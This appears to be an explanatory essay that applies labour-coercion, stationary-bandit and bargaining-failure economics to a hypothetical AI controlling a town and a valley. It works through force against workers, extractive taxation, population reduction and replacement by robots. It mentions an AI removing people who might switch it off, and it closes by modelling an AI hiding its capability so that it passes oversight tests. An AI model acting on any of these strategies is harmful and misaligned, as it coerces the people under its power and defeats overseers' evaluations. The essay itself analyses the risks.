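Here P<sub>f</sub> and P<sub>s</sub> are what a free worker and a slave produce, W<sub>f</sub> is the free worker's wage, and W<sub>s</sub> is the cost of keeping the slave. Domar argued that an owner may still save more by keeping slaves as machinery improves, because the same progress is likely to raise free wages. The cotton gin, for example, made slavery in the American South much more profitable. Domar was answering a common assumption that slavery would die out because free workers are better motivated and machinery would widen their advantage.

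### Scarce labour and serfdom

Domar's main hypothesis explains why W<sub>f</sub> might be high enough to make force attractive. If good land is free and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on its own farm, it won't work for a landowner for less than 100 sacks. But the family grows no more on the landowner's fields than on its own, so the landowner has nothing left after paying it. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but not all three.

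His main example was Russia. From the late fifteenth century, the government in Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land, which was useless to them without peasants to work it. Peasants were leaving for the newly conquered country along the Volga, and landowners competed for those who stayed. The peasants were free before 1550, but over the next hundred years the government gradually took away their right to move and they became serfs.

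Domar admitted that free land alone doesn't produce slavery. The American North had plenty of free land but became a region of family farms, because forced labour also needs a government that will enforce it. He also admitted that his theory didn't explain why serfdom failed to return to England after 1348, when the Black Death left much land and few workers. He suspected that landowners couldn't unite to restore serfdom because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates.

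Other historians have argued that the scarcity of labor freed the serfs of Western Europe, because they could find better opportunities elsewhere, particularly in the towns. But serfdom became harsher in Eastern Europe when the population there fell. So if we know only that the technicians are hard to replace, we can't tell whether the AI will offer them more money or stop them from leaving.

### Why force and effort rise together

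In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which scarcity can have either effect. An employer first buys "guns", meaning anything that makes refusal more painful, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or a friendly court. A worker who could have got ū elsewhere gets only ū − g by refusing, where g is the amount of coercion. The employer then offers a wage for success and a punishment for failure. The employer can see whether the work succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, and can't fine a worker who has no savings.

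In the town, let v be the value to the AI of a successful repair, and let a be the chance that the repair succeeds, which rises with the technician's effort. The AI pays a wage w after a success and nothing after a failure, so its average profit on a repair is

a(v − w) − the cost of guns

The lowest wage that will make the technician accept the job and try hard enough is

w = c(a) + (1 − a)c′(a) + ū − g

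The function c(a) is the cost of her effort, and c′(a) is how fast that cost rises as she tries harder. Each unit of g lowers the wage by one unit. The AI also adds one unit to the punishment for failure, so she has as much reason to try as before.

The AI pays the wage only when a repair succeeds, so each unit of g saves it a on average. Suppose a fence makes refusing the job worse for the technician by 10 units. If she succeeds half the time, the fence saves the AI an average of 5 per attempted repair. If she works harder and succeeds nine times in ten, it saves 9. A fence that cost 7 per attempted repair would be worth building only in the second case. Force also makes effort cheaper to buy, so the AI will want more effort. Force and effort are therefore what economists call complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable.

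The technician loses the full 10 units in both cases, while the AI gains 5 or 9 and still pays for the fence. Coercion in this model therefore always takes more from workers than it gives employers.

For a numerical example, let her effort cost −10 ln(1 − a) and let guns cost 0.05g². The AI's best choices are then:

| Value of a successful repair (v) | Her outside option (ū) | Chance of success (a) | Coercion (g) | Wage for a success (w) | What she is left with (ū − g) |
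|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 77% | 7.7 | 27 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 15 | 74% | 7.4 | 31 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 87% | 8.7 | 32 | 1.3 |

When the worker's outside option improves from 10 to 15, the AI uses slightly less force, rather than more to cancel out the better offer. Her effort now costs more, so the AI accepts less of it. It then pays the wage less often, so each gun saves it less. She gains a little more than 5 units because she has a better alternative and faces less coercion.

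When a repair becomes more valuable to the AI, she is worse off, because the AI wants more effort from her and buys more guns. Her wage is the highest in the table, but it doesn't make up for the harder work and harsher threats. In a free market, by contrast, people often earn more at productive firms and keep part of the gain. High pay is therefore poor evidence that a worker is free. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that forced labourers often receive incomes close to those of comparable free workers.

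The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slaves in the American South were highly productive, and argued that slavery may have been efficient. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that force can raise output, but in their model it can also push effort so high that the extra output is worth less than the suffering needed to produce it. They also find that a market in slaves makes the slaves worse off, because it moves them to the most productive owners, who use the most force. If AIs could sell one another their technicians' contracts, the technicians might be worse off for the same reason.

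### When scarcity leads to more force

Now suppose half the technicians in the region die in an epidemic. Each repair becomes more valuable to the AI, which raises v and gives the AI a reason to use more force. But other employers also want the survivors more, which raises ū and gives the AI a reason to use less. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarcity increases coercion only if it raises the value of the work by more than it raises the outside option. If v rises by 20, for example, the AI will use more force if ū rises by 5 and less if ū rises by 30.

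This plausibly explains the two histories. In Western Europe, the survivors of the Black Death had towns to go to. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and its population fell while western buyers wanted its grain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as an interpretation and don't test it with data.

A worker's outside option also depends on where she is likely to end up if she runs away. Suppose a free job in the city is worth 15, but a technician who escapes has an even chance of ending up with another AI that uses 5 units of coercion. In the model, this lowers her outside option from 15 to 10. Every employer that uses force therefore makes it easier for the others to do so, even if they never cooperate.

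A scarcity of workers can also discourage force, because some of the guns would go unused. If the AI has to build its prison before it knows how many technicians it will catch, it is more likely to build one where people are plentiful. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had earlier found that European colonisers were more likely to set up forced labour where the population was dense.

### Skills that only one employer wants

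Force discourages people from learning what their employer most needs. A technician who fears hold-up already has little reason to learn about the AI's unusual pumps. Under coercion, she may lose by learning even if the training is free. If the training raised the value of her repairs from 60 to 100, her payoff in the table would fall from 2.3 to 1.3. She would do better to learn a trade that the city pays for, and she even has a reason to damage the pumps so that her work is worth less.

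The AI has the opposite incentives. It would willingly train the worker to repair its pumps, but not to do anything that would help her find another job.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may explain why employers have used force mostly for hard, simple work and seldom for work that takes care. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea had given a psychological explanation, that fear makes people work hard but not carefully. He noted that some galleys had free crews because their arrangement of oars required skilled rowers. Both explanations suggest that the AI in the town would have trouble forcing good repairs out of people who know more about its pumps than it does.

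### Why a single buyer may prefer force

Even an AI that could easily attract more workers may prefer to force them if it is the only employer. *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* (Naidu and Dube, 2024) explains that many employers have a choice over what they pay, which introductory economics leaves out by treating wages as set by the market. The extreme case is monopsony, in which there is only one buyer of labor.

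Suppose the AI needs simple labour and must pay everyone the same wage. If it has L workers, one more adds about 100 − L units of output. To attract L workers, it has to offer a wage of L, because some people will work for very little and others want more. If many employers competed for these people, they would together hire 50 people at a wage of 50.

A lone AI hires only 33 workers, at a wage of 33. To attract a 34th, it would have to pay that worker 34 and raise the wage of each of the other 33 by one, for a total of 67. The new worker would add slightly less than that, so the AI stops hiring. But if it could force someone to work without raising anyone else's wage, it would gain as long as the coercion cost less than about 67.

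The AI might spend 60 on guards to force someone who would have worked for 34. If each forced worker costs it 60, its best choice is to hire 30 people at a wage of 30 and force another 10. Its free workers lose too, because the forced labour lets it cut their wage from 33 to 30. If employers competed for workers, forcing someone would save money only when it cost less than the wage of 50.

The AI has less reason to use force if it can pay each person a different wage. It could then hire the 34th worker for 34 and keep hiring until it had 50 workers. It would not need guards unless they cost less than 50 per person. An AI that had watched the townspeople for years might know the lowest wage each would accept. Workers paid that wage would be free to leave, but they would be no better off than without the job.

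Economists still study how force and market power interact. *Coercion and Monopsony in Modern American Manufacturing* (Helper, Naidu and colleagues, 2025) examines both in Alabama's use of prison labour.

### Sugar planters after slavery

The best evidence that employers use force to limit workers' alternatives comes from the British West Indies. For *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (2015), Dippel, Greif and Trefler collected annual records from 14 sugar colonies between 1838, when slavery ended, and 1913. Former slaves left the plantations in large numbers, and wages jumped. By 1848 wages had fallen back to their old level, because the planters had learned to use the legislature, the courts and the police.

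They did this in four main ways. They treated a worker's cottage and garden as security for a year's labour, and evicted anyone who left early or refused to work long hours at harvest. They kept former slaves from acquiring land by refusing to sell it in small lots and by taxing small farms heavily. They had people jailed for squatting on abandoned estates, sometimes by treating trespass as theft. They brought in indentured workers from India while making it hard for local people to emigrate.

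The price of sugar fell by three quarters over the period. This should have lowered wages, since planters had less use for workers, but wages across the colonies were unrelated to the price. Dippel and colleagues argue that cheap sugar also weakened the planters, who could no longer afford as much coercion. To separate the two effects, they used sugar's share of a colony's exports as a measure of the planters' power.

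| | Where sugar remained dominant | Where sugar disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of lower demand for labour on wages | −24% | −24% |
| Effect of weaker planters on wages | None | +44% |
| Total change in wages | −24% | +20% |
| Change in the imprisonment rate linked to weaker planters | None | −54% |

The wage figures are changes in logarithms, which is why they add up and why they are only roughly equal to percentages.

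Rising wages might themselves have caused the planters' decline. To check this, Dippel and colleagues predicted the decline from hurricanes and from how much of each colony's land suited sugar, neither of which wages could affect, and they got similar results. Their measure of coercion is weaker, because the records don't include the reasons people went to prison. The size of the effect is also uncertain. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, the researchers' summary of their work, estimates a larger effect, with wages rising 60 per cent when the planters lost half their economic power. It attributes about three quarters of the effect on wages to reduced coercion.

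How easily planters could close off the alternatives depended on geography. Barbados is low and flat, and more than 95 per cent of it belonged to plantations, so people who refused plantation work had nowhere to go. In St Vincent, sugar grew only near the coast, and 70 per cent of the land was still publicly owned. Former slaves settled the hills and grew their own crops. The two islands had much the same system before 1838, and the hills made little difference until people were free to move there. Both islands fit Domar's rule. Barbados kept its landowners because it had no free land, while St Vincent, which had free land and free peasants, gradually lost its planters.

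Dippel and colleagues add that most of the planters were not monopsonists. They often bargained with workers individually and faced strikes on their own estates, but they could still hold wages down together because they controlled the government. Competition between AIs would therefore not protect the technicians if the AIs all lobbied for the same laws.

### Prison for leaving a job

Force was also common in Britain, the first industrial economy. Until 1875, a worker who left a job before the contract ended could face criminal charges under Master and Servant law. The employer complained, the police arrested the worker, and a magistrate threatened prison unless the worker went back. An 1823 act allowed up to three months of hard labour. An 1867 reform replaced immediate imprisonment with fines, but workers who couldn't pay or wouldn't return could still go to jail.

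Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, studied these prosecutions in 219 districts of England and Wales. There were more than 10,000 a year between 1858 and 1875, more than for petty theft. Employers won at least 70 per cent of their cases in every set of records cited in the paper. Most of the cases Naidu and Yuchtman examined were about workers leaving early.

Naidu and Yuchtman tested whether employers in nineteenth-century Britain used the law to keep workers when labour was in demand. When changes in prices made textiles, iron or coal more profitable, prosecutions rose in the districts that produced them. Employers could threaten to prosecute a worker who had a better offer instead of matching it. After Parliament abolished criminal penalties for breaking employment contracts in 1875, wages rose faster in the counties that had seen the most prosecutions, and responded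 more to changes in demand. The rise in prosecutions fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that employers use more force when the work becomes more valuable.

But the law may also have helped workers get steady wages. In 1844, when mine owners replaced a yearly contract with a monthly one, the miners asked for a six-month contract because they valued secure pay. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that employers could promise steady wages through bad years only if workers couldn't leave in good ones. The law made workers' promises to stay believable, and employers generally kept their promises about wages, partly because workers could sue and partly because employers valued their reputations. A technician might likewise accept a contract she can't break if it protects her in a slump, but only if somebody can also enforce it against the AI.

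### What would change if the employer were an AI

Supervision has always been one of the main expenses of forced labour, and an AI could make it very cheap. If cameras showed exactly how hard a technician was working, the AI could demand a fixed amount of effort and pay for it every time. Each unit of g would then save it a full unit. In the table's example, the AI would set g at 10 whatever her outside option was, leaving her with nothing if that option was worth 10 and with 5 if it was worth 15. A better offer from the city would still help her, but would no longer make the AI use less force.

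Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that with perfect monitoring nobody would be punished, because everyone would do what the employer required. A visitor to the town might see no violence and conclude that the technicians worked there by choice. A better test would be what happens to someone who tries to leave.

An AI could also control people's alternatives more completely than the planters did. The planters had no use for the hills of St Vincent, but the AI in the town has already bought the other employers, and it could buy the road and the water supply too. If other AIs then took over most of the jobs in the city, the technicians' alternatives would get worse without anyone threatening them.

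Economists disagree about whether such a fall would lead to more force. Domar argued that slavery becomes pointless once free workers are so poor that they will work for little more than food. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model implies that people with worse alternatives face more coercion. They differ partly because Domar's owner saves only the part of the wage above what it costs to keep a slave alive. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer also has to reward effort that it can't see, and can use force to replace some of that reward with punishment. Domar also assumed that the work itself loses value as workers become plentiful. If AIs took over office jobs while pump repairs remained valuable, Acemoglu and Wolitzky's assumptions would fit better, and the technicians would be at greater risk of coercion.

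The strongest reason to expect an AI to pay is that it needs technical work, in which carelessness or sabotage can do a lot of damage. Using the figures at the start of the section, force saves 35 units a year per technician, so it stops being worthwhile if carelessness and sabotage cost the AI more than that. A technician who overlooks a leak may destroy a whole hall of chips, whereas a field hand who works badly spoils one row of cane. A technician who understands the equipment better than the AI does can also disguise sabotage as an honest mistake.

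This protection lasts only while she has that advantage. If anyone could do the repairs by following instructions through an earpiece, her job would become simple and easy to supervise, and employers have most often used force for that kind of work. People might therefore face more coercion when the AI needs only their physical labour than when it still needs their judgement.

Resistance also makes force more expensive. In 1865, a dispute over a villager's animals grazing on an abandoned estate started a rebellion at Morant Bay in Jamaica, in which 600 people died. The planters could survive a lost harvest, and they had the support of the British Empire. A data centre that depends on one substation may be much easier to damage than a plantation, so a small uprising could cost the AI more than years of wages. But the AI would also have more reason to guard the substation, and once it had paid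 for the guards, it could use them to keep the technicians at work for little extra money.

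## Judging whether an AI would keep a population and live off its output

An AI that can force people to work still has to decide how much of their output to take. Suppose the AI in the town gains control of the whole valley, where people mine copper, make spare parts and grow food. If it takes everything they produce this year, they will have little to live on next year and no reason to work. It could instead farm them by taking a share every year and keeping them fit to produce more.

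Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects might prefer to keep them and live off their output. He got the idea from reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

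A roving bandit robs a village and moves on, so he loses nothing if the villagers starve. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to keep producing, driving off other thieves, and forbidding anyone to kill or maim them. Olson called this stake an encompassing interest. The larger the share of a society's income a ruler receives, the more he loses when that income falls. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thought it misleading to compare him to a wolf hunting elk.

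### How much a keeper takes

Suppose the valley produces 100 units a year with no tax, and people work less as the tax rate t rises, so output is 100(1 − t). The AI then collects 100t(1 − t).

| Tax rate | Output | The AI collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |

The AI collects the most, 25, by setting the tax rate at 50 per cent. Output is then half of what it would be without the tax, and people keep a quarter of what they would have had. The AI's encompassing interest gives it a reason not to tax above 50 per cent, but no reason to tax less.

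The same interest leads the AI to spend something on the valley. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) models a ruler who maximizes tY − G, where t is the tax rate, Y is output, and G is his spending on things that raise output, such as roads and policing. He keeps spending until one more unit of G adds 1/t units to output. At a tax rate of one half, the AI would build a flood wall costing 10 only if the wall raised output by at least 20. A wall that raised output by 15 would benefit the valley as a whole, but the AI would not build it.

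The people could not easily fill the gap themselves. Azfar and McGuire prove that a democratic local government under such a ruler would choose to do nothing, because his taxes are already so high. If the valley's council added a 2 per cent tax, output would fall from 50 to 48, and people would lose about 2 units for the council to raise 1. Spending that unit would return only about 2, because the AI would already have funded everything that returned more. The AI would take half of that return, so people would get back about 1 unit for the 2 they lost.

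A ruler who also earns income in the economy he taxes will take less from it. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove this for a ruling majority, which loses wages as well as tax revenue when output falls. If the majority earns a large enough share of the income, it takes nothing for itself. The same reasoning applies to an AI that owns businesses in the valley. If those businesses earned a third of the valley's income, and shrank when the rest of the economy did, the AI's best tax rate would be 25 per cent, falling to zero if they earned half.

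### Thompson's rational autocrat

Thompson applies Olson's argument to a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare and that no government can punish. In one version of the model, several such AIs each control a territory and cannot raid one another's, but people can move. If an AI seizes everything, it gets S in the first period. People then move part of their production to a rival for good, and it gets only s in each later period. If it skims, taking little enough that people stay, it gets T every time. It therefore prefers skimming if

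T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

In the next version people have nowhere to go, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one of them dominates the rest. The condition stays the same, but the later takings fall to s because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, an AI that taxes gives up 60 now to get 30 more in every later period. It will tax if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67.

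Thompson treats T as fixed, so the condition does not show how much people gain from being able to leave, but the valley example gives some idea. Suppose a rival AI next door taxes at 30 per cent, which would leave people with 49, and moving there would be as bad for them as losing 9 a year. The valley's AI must then leave them at least 40, so it can't tax above about 37 per cent, and it collects 23 instead of 25. People gain 15, while the AI loses less than 2 and would not build a border fence that cost more than it loses. If the rival also taxed at 50 per cent, people would gain nothing from an open border.

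Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and concludes that it would govern as a "rational autocrat". It might even cap what it takes to encourage people to produce more. Olson was less hopeful about human rulers' promises to limit what they take, because an autocrat can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them.

According to Thompson, the same logic applies to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could take from them in the long run, and it would avoid torture that made them less productive. Thompson thinks this would protect people from "gratuitous cruelty". It would not rule out profitable cruelty, though. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, harsher threats can increase both effort and profit, and an AI would have no reason to give up such threats.

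### How long the stake lasts

An AI that could live for ever might still expect to lose control of the valley next year. If it has a chance q of losing control in each period, its effective discount factor is δ(1 − q). With δ = 0.95 and the figures above, it would tax people rather than take everything at once as long as q was below about 30 per cent. If it expected an even chance that a rival or a newer model would displace it, it would take everything. Olson argued similarly that a king who expects to rule for only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it.

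*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) provides the best test of this idea. It studies the FDLR, an armed group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that grew out of the forces responsible for the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. By 2009 the group controlled most of the villages in one chiefdom, where it collected taxes, ran courts and rarely attacked anyone. Kindness is an unlikely explanation for this restraint, because the group had weak ties to the Congolese villagers. A poll tax brought it about $500 a year from each village, six times what it got there from pillage.

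In 2009 the Congolese army, with support from the United Nations, drove the group into a nearby forest, where it could no longer tax the villages it had ruled but could still raid them. Its pillaging of those villages rose by 350 per cent, while its pillaging of other villages did not change. A former member of an armed group told the researchers, "Those who prefer to pillage, it is because they know they cannot stay." The size of the increase is uncertain, because the group had ruled only 18 of the 239 villages in the study and had seldom pillaged them before. But Henn and colleagues also checked whether retaliation, migration or a wider change in the group's strategy explained the result, and found that none of them did.

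A later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, warns that a weak state may make people less safe by trying to extend its own taxation into remote areas. Similarly, if people trying to free the valley ended the AI's hold on it but left the AI able to attack, the AI could start raiding the valley instead of taxing it.

Whether people are better off under a stationary bandit depends on the alternative. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2020) found that having one increased welfare in eastern Congo, where the alternative was often violent disorder. But *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001) shows that a predatory state can leave people worse off than anarchy, because a ruler who provides protection may also raise taxes by more than the protection is worth to them. The people in the valley had peace before the AI took over,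 and compared with that, they lose three quarters of their income.

Sánchez de la Sierra also found that armed groups settled where they could see what there was to tax. When demand for coltan rose, they set up at the mines, because coltan is bulky and miners can't hide it. Gold is easy to hide, so when demand for it rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings. An AI with cameras and access to everyone's payments could find something to tax almost anywhere.

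Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises a different objection, that Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. An AI might pursue output more consistently than they did. But if it had a more important goal, such as removing anyone who might switch it off, it could ruin the valley as they ruined much of the countryside they ruled.

### What a keeper has no reason to protect

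An encompassing interest protects what a population produces. It protects a particular person only if losing that person would reduce the AI's takings, and it doesn't protect the size of the population. Suppose that in a valley of N people, one more person adds 100 − N units of output and needs 40 units for food and housing. The valley could support 120 people if they consumed everything they produced. The AI gets the largest surplus with 60 people, so it has a reason to halve a population of 120 by limiting births or by worse means.

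Farming a population also has to bring the keeper more than the alternatives would. Olson notes that the simplest hunting and gathering societies hardly ever kept slaves, because captives did not produce enough beyond their own needs to support guards. An AI might likewise get more from the valley's land, water and electricity without the people. If it could get 60 a year by giving these resources to robots, seizing everything would bring it 100 at first and 60 a year afterwards, while taxing would bring only 40 a year. Even a very patient AI would then not keep the people, and its patience would give it more reason to invest in the robots.

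The argument also gives no reason to expect the AI to protect people's freedom. *Predatory States and Failing States* (Dixit, 2006) says that rulers tend to withhold public goods that would help their subjects communicate and organise. It mentions that Mobutu, the dictator of Zaire, supposedly advised another dictator never to build roads, because his enemies would use them to reach the capital. For the same reason, the valley's AI might build excellent clinics but shut down the telephone network.

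Dixit also points out that Olson assumes a tax that takes the same proportion of everyone's income. People in the valley keep 25 units only because a higher rate would discourage them from working. An AI that knew what each person could produce might instead demand a fixed amount. If the valley's people needed 20 units to stay fit for work, it could demand 80 and let them keep anything above that. Their extra work would be untaxed, so output could stay at 100, and the AI would get 80 instead of 25. People would be left with 20 instead of 25, even though output would have doubled. Human rulers have moved some way in this direction. Olson credits Stalin with a system that could tax different kinds of income at different effective rates, and says that it let communist governments take a larger share of output than any others had.

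Thompson's condition also depends on how people respond to robbery. In the example, their output falls so far that the AI can take only 10 a year afterwards. If surveillance and threats kept them working, so that the AI could still take 35 a year, it would prefer a tax of 40 only if δ were at least 0.92. The better the AI is at forcing people to work without reward, the less reason it has to leave them more than they need to keep working.

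### What ants do to the aphids they keep

Ants keep aphids for their honeydew without any plan or contract, and biologists have measured some of what each side gains and loses. *Comparative Studies of Perianal Structures in Myrmecophilous Aphids (Hemiptera, Aphididae)* reports that ants protect aphids from predators and disease and carry them to better feeding places. *Lasius flavus ants protect root aphid eggs from predators and pathogens* describes how some ants also guard aphid eggs through the winter. Eggs produce no honeydew, so the ants benefit from this care only after the eggs hatch.

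But the ants also restrict the aphids' movement. They slow the aphids' walking, remove the wings of some and use chemicals to interfere with wing development in others, according to *Ant semiochemicals limit apterous aphid dispersal*. This keeps more aphids close together when they would otherwise leave, which gives the ants more honeydew and prey. Vincent Jansen, one of the researchers, said in Imperial College London's *Herding aphids* (2007) that both sides benefit but that the aphids are "manipulated to their disadvantage".

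Early human states fit this pattern too. Olson cites an anthropologist's finding that the first ones arose mainly on farmland surrounded by deserts, mountains or sea, where defeated people could not easily leave and support themselves elsewhere. The terrain kept people from leaving, which the ants achieve by removing wings. An AI without such natural barriers would have more reason to create its own if people could take valuable skills with them and had somewhere good to go.

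Keepers also influence how large their animals grow and how many there are. *Contrasting Effects of Mutualistic Ants (Solenopsis invicta) and Predatory Ladybugs* reports that cotton aphids were smaller when fire ants tended them, perhaps because making so much honeydew takes energy they would otherwise use to grow. The researchers think this may still harm aphids far less than having to produce winged young to escape predators. In another experiment, described in *Ant Larval Demand Reduces Aphid Colony Growth Rates in an Ant-Aphid Interaction*, the number of aphids depended partly on what the ants needed at the time. After a week, plants without ants had an average of 147 aphids. Plants tended by ant colonies without larvae had about the same number, but plants tended by colonies with larvae to feed had only 119.

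*Chemical camouflage* cites a finding by the biologist Sakata that ants were less likely to eat aphids that had just given them honeydew. Ants may also manage which aphids live together. In *Ants farm subterranean aphids mostly in single clone groups*, Ivens, Kronauer and colleagues (2012) found that the aphids in a group were mostly genetically identical, and asked whether this was prudent husbandry that supplied the ants with both sugar and protein.

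People treat farm animals in much the same way, but deliberately. A dairy farmer gives a cow food, shelter and veterinary care. The farmer also fences her in, decides when she breeds and with which bull, and usually takes her calf away soon after birth. Cows can live for about twenty years, but most farmers have them slaughtered much earlier, once they give too little milk or fail to conceive. We can infer from a cow's good health until then that she is valuable to the farmer, but not how the farmer will treat her when she no longer is.

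People would be harder to farm than cows because they can organise, hide what they know and sabotage equipment. An AI that needed their skill would have to take this into account. But farmers have bred cattle to be docile, and an AI that controlled who had children, or how those children grew up, could try to make people docile too. Over several generations, it might remove the resistance that had made it treat them carefully.

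## Judging when an AI would replace the people it needs

Suppose the AI in the town can buy robots that do all the technicians' work. They cost 300 units, and from the next year they save it 30 units a year, which is what the technicians cost minus what the robots cost to run. An AI that pays R once to save w in every later period gains if

δw/(1 − δ) > R

If R = 300 and w = 30, an AI with δ = 0.90 values the savings from replacing the technicians at 270, which is less than R, so it keeps them. An AI with δ = 0.95 values the savings at 570 and replaces them.

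This weakens the hope that a patient AI would keep people and tax them. Patience gives an AI a reason not to steal from people, but it also makes expensive substitutes for them worth buying. In the earlier example of taxing or stealing, the AI preferred to tax if δ was at least 0.67. Here it prefers to replace people once δ is above about 0.91.

People's power to refuse raises w. With a 30 per cent chance of a walkout, the AI lost an average of 21 units a year, and robots would save those 21 units as well as the other 30. Even the AI with δ = 0.90 would value these savings at 459 units and buy the robots. The technicians could postpone their replacement by accepting less pay, since at δ = 0.95 the robots aren't worth buying if they save less than about 16 units a year. Forced labour may also postpone it, if force makes the technicians cheaper to keep.

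The AI might wait even when the robots are already worth buying. An AI with δ = 0.95 that expects them to cost 240 next year gains 270 by buying now and about 314 by waiting. People could therefore stay at work for years while robots get cheaper, and then lose their jobs soon after the price stops falling.

An AI that doubts its robots will last also has a reason to keep some technicians in reserve. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It site, argues that a superintelligence would find better options than people for almost any task. It argues that a superintelligence would not even need people for their varied opinions, because it could design a wider variety of AI minds. The page's evidence is that a person and an AI together play chess worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use an AI often diagnose patients worse than the AI does alone.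 These results are little evidence about physical repairs such as mending pumps. But even if an AI kept a reserve crew for such work, it might need only a few dozen people.

The date when an AI expects to replace people affects decisions long before it arrives. If training a technician takes ten years and the AI expects robots to do the job in eight, it has no reason to pay for apprentices, and young people have little reason to apply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. It reinforces itself, because a shortage of skilled people makes the need for robots more urgent.

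### Why a stronger AI can't promise to keep today's terms

The technicians might offer to keep the data centre running while the AI builds its robots, in return for a lifetime pension. Both sides could gain from this deal. But once the robots work, the AI has no reason to keep paying, and the technicians can no longer force it to.

Political scientists have studied the same problem as a cause of war. War destroys things, so there is always some division of what's in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed that they may fight anyway if one side is growing stronger and can't promise not to use its strength later. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

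Suppose people and an AI divide 100 units a year. A war would permanently destroy 20 and give the winner the other 80. People would have a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, but from next year the AI's robots would reduce that to 40 per cent. The AI could then expect 48 units a year from fighting, so it would accept no less. That would leave people at most 52 a year, which is less than the 56 they could expect from fighting now.

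At δ = 0.95, fighting now is worth 1,120 to people. Peace is worth at most 1,088, even if the AI lets them have all 100 units this year. So they fight, although both sides would do better with a permanent split of 60 for people and 40 for the AI. The AI can't guarantee that split, because it would demand 48 as soon as its robots were ready.

Whether people would fight an AI that is replacing them depends partly on how fast they lose power. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by not fighting. If people's chance of winning fell to 40 per cent in three equal yearly steps, peace could be worth up to about 1,177 units to them, and they would not fight, though they would still end up with 52 units a year. An AI that wants to avoid a war may therefore do better to replace people slowly.

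The growing side can also avoid a war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. The AI could leave the technicians in charge of its substation, though this would reassure them only if it couldn't easily take the substation back.

People may also refuse concessions that look trivial. In 1939 Finland would not give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, largely because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. The technicians might likewise refuse to let the AI test a single repair robot.

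Fearon is cautious about how many wars this explains. German leaders in 1914 were more willing to risk war because they feared Russia's growing power, but he doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

### When people would halt the transition

If people can stop the AI from becoming independent, they don't have to fight it. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first period, people can halt the transition and keep their present terms, or let the AI become more capable and bargain with it again. They halt if they expect the new bargain to be worse for them. If they would halt at one level of AI independence, they would also halt at any higher level. The same is true of the AI's bargaining power and of what people would lose in a conflict.

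Suppose the technicians get 55 units a year and the AI gets 45. Robots would raise the total to 300, but the AI would then give the technicians only 35. The technicians would block the robots, even though both sides would gain if the AI gave them 60 and kept 240. If the AI could commit to that split, they would allow the robots. Mohseni proves that when such binding promises are possible, people halt only if no deal would be better for both sides. But someone has to enforce the promise, and the AI may later outthink them.

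Making the AI care more about people can at first make wasteful halts more common. In one of Mohseni's examples, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. People halted wastefully in 65 per cent of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power when the AI had no alignment, and in 86 per cent when its alignment was 0.8. The moderately aligned AI gave people so much in the first period that they had more to lose by continuing. Wasteful halts fell to 43 per cent at an alignment of 0.99 and disappeared at 0.998. Like Mohseni's other percentages, these are not forecasts.

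People may act too late if they wait until an AI is fully independent. Mohseni also considers a scenario in which an AI's independence, its bargaining power and the harm that a conflict would do to people all rise together. In this scenario, people become worse off than they were before AI once it can produce about 34 per cent of its output alone, though a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until about 67 per cent.

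### Why a capable AI would hide what it can do

Suppose the town council announces that it will block the robots if tests show that the AI could run the data centre without people. If the AI could do so, it would then have a reason to fail the tests.

In Mohseni's model, people halt any AI that they know to be highly capable. Let V be what the AI gains if they let it continue, and η the chance that a test detects it hiding its ability. Hiding benefits the AI if it gives up less than (1 − η)V to do so. If V = 100 and the test detects hiding 40 per cent of the time, the AI will hide its ability whenever it gives up less than 60 by doing so.

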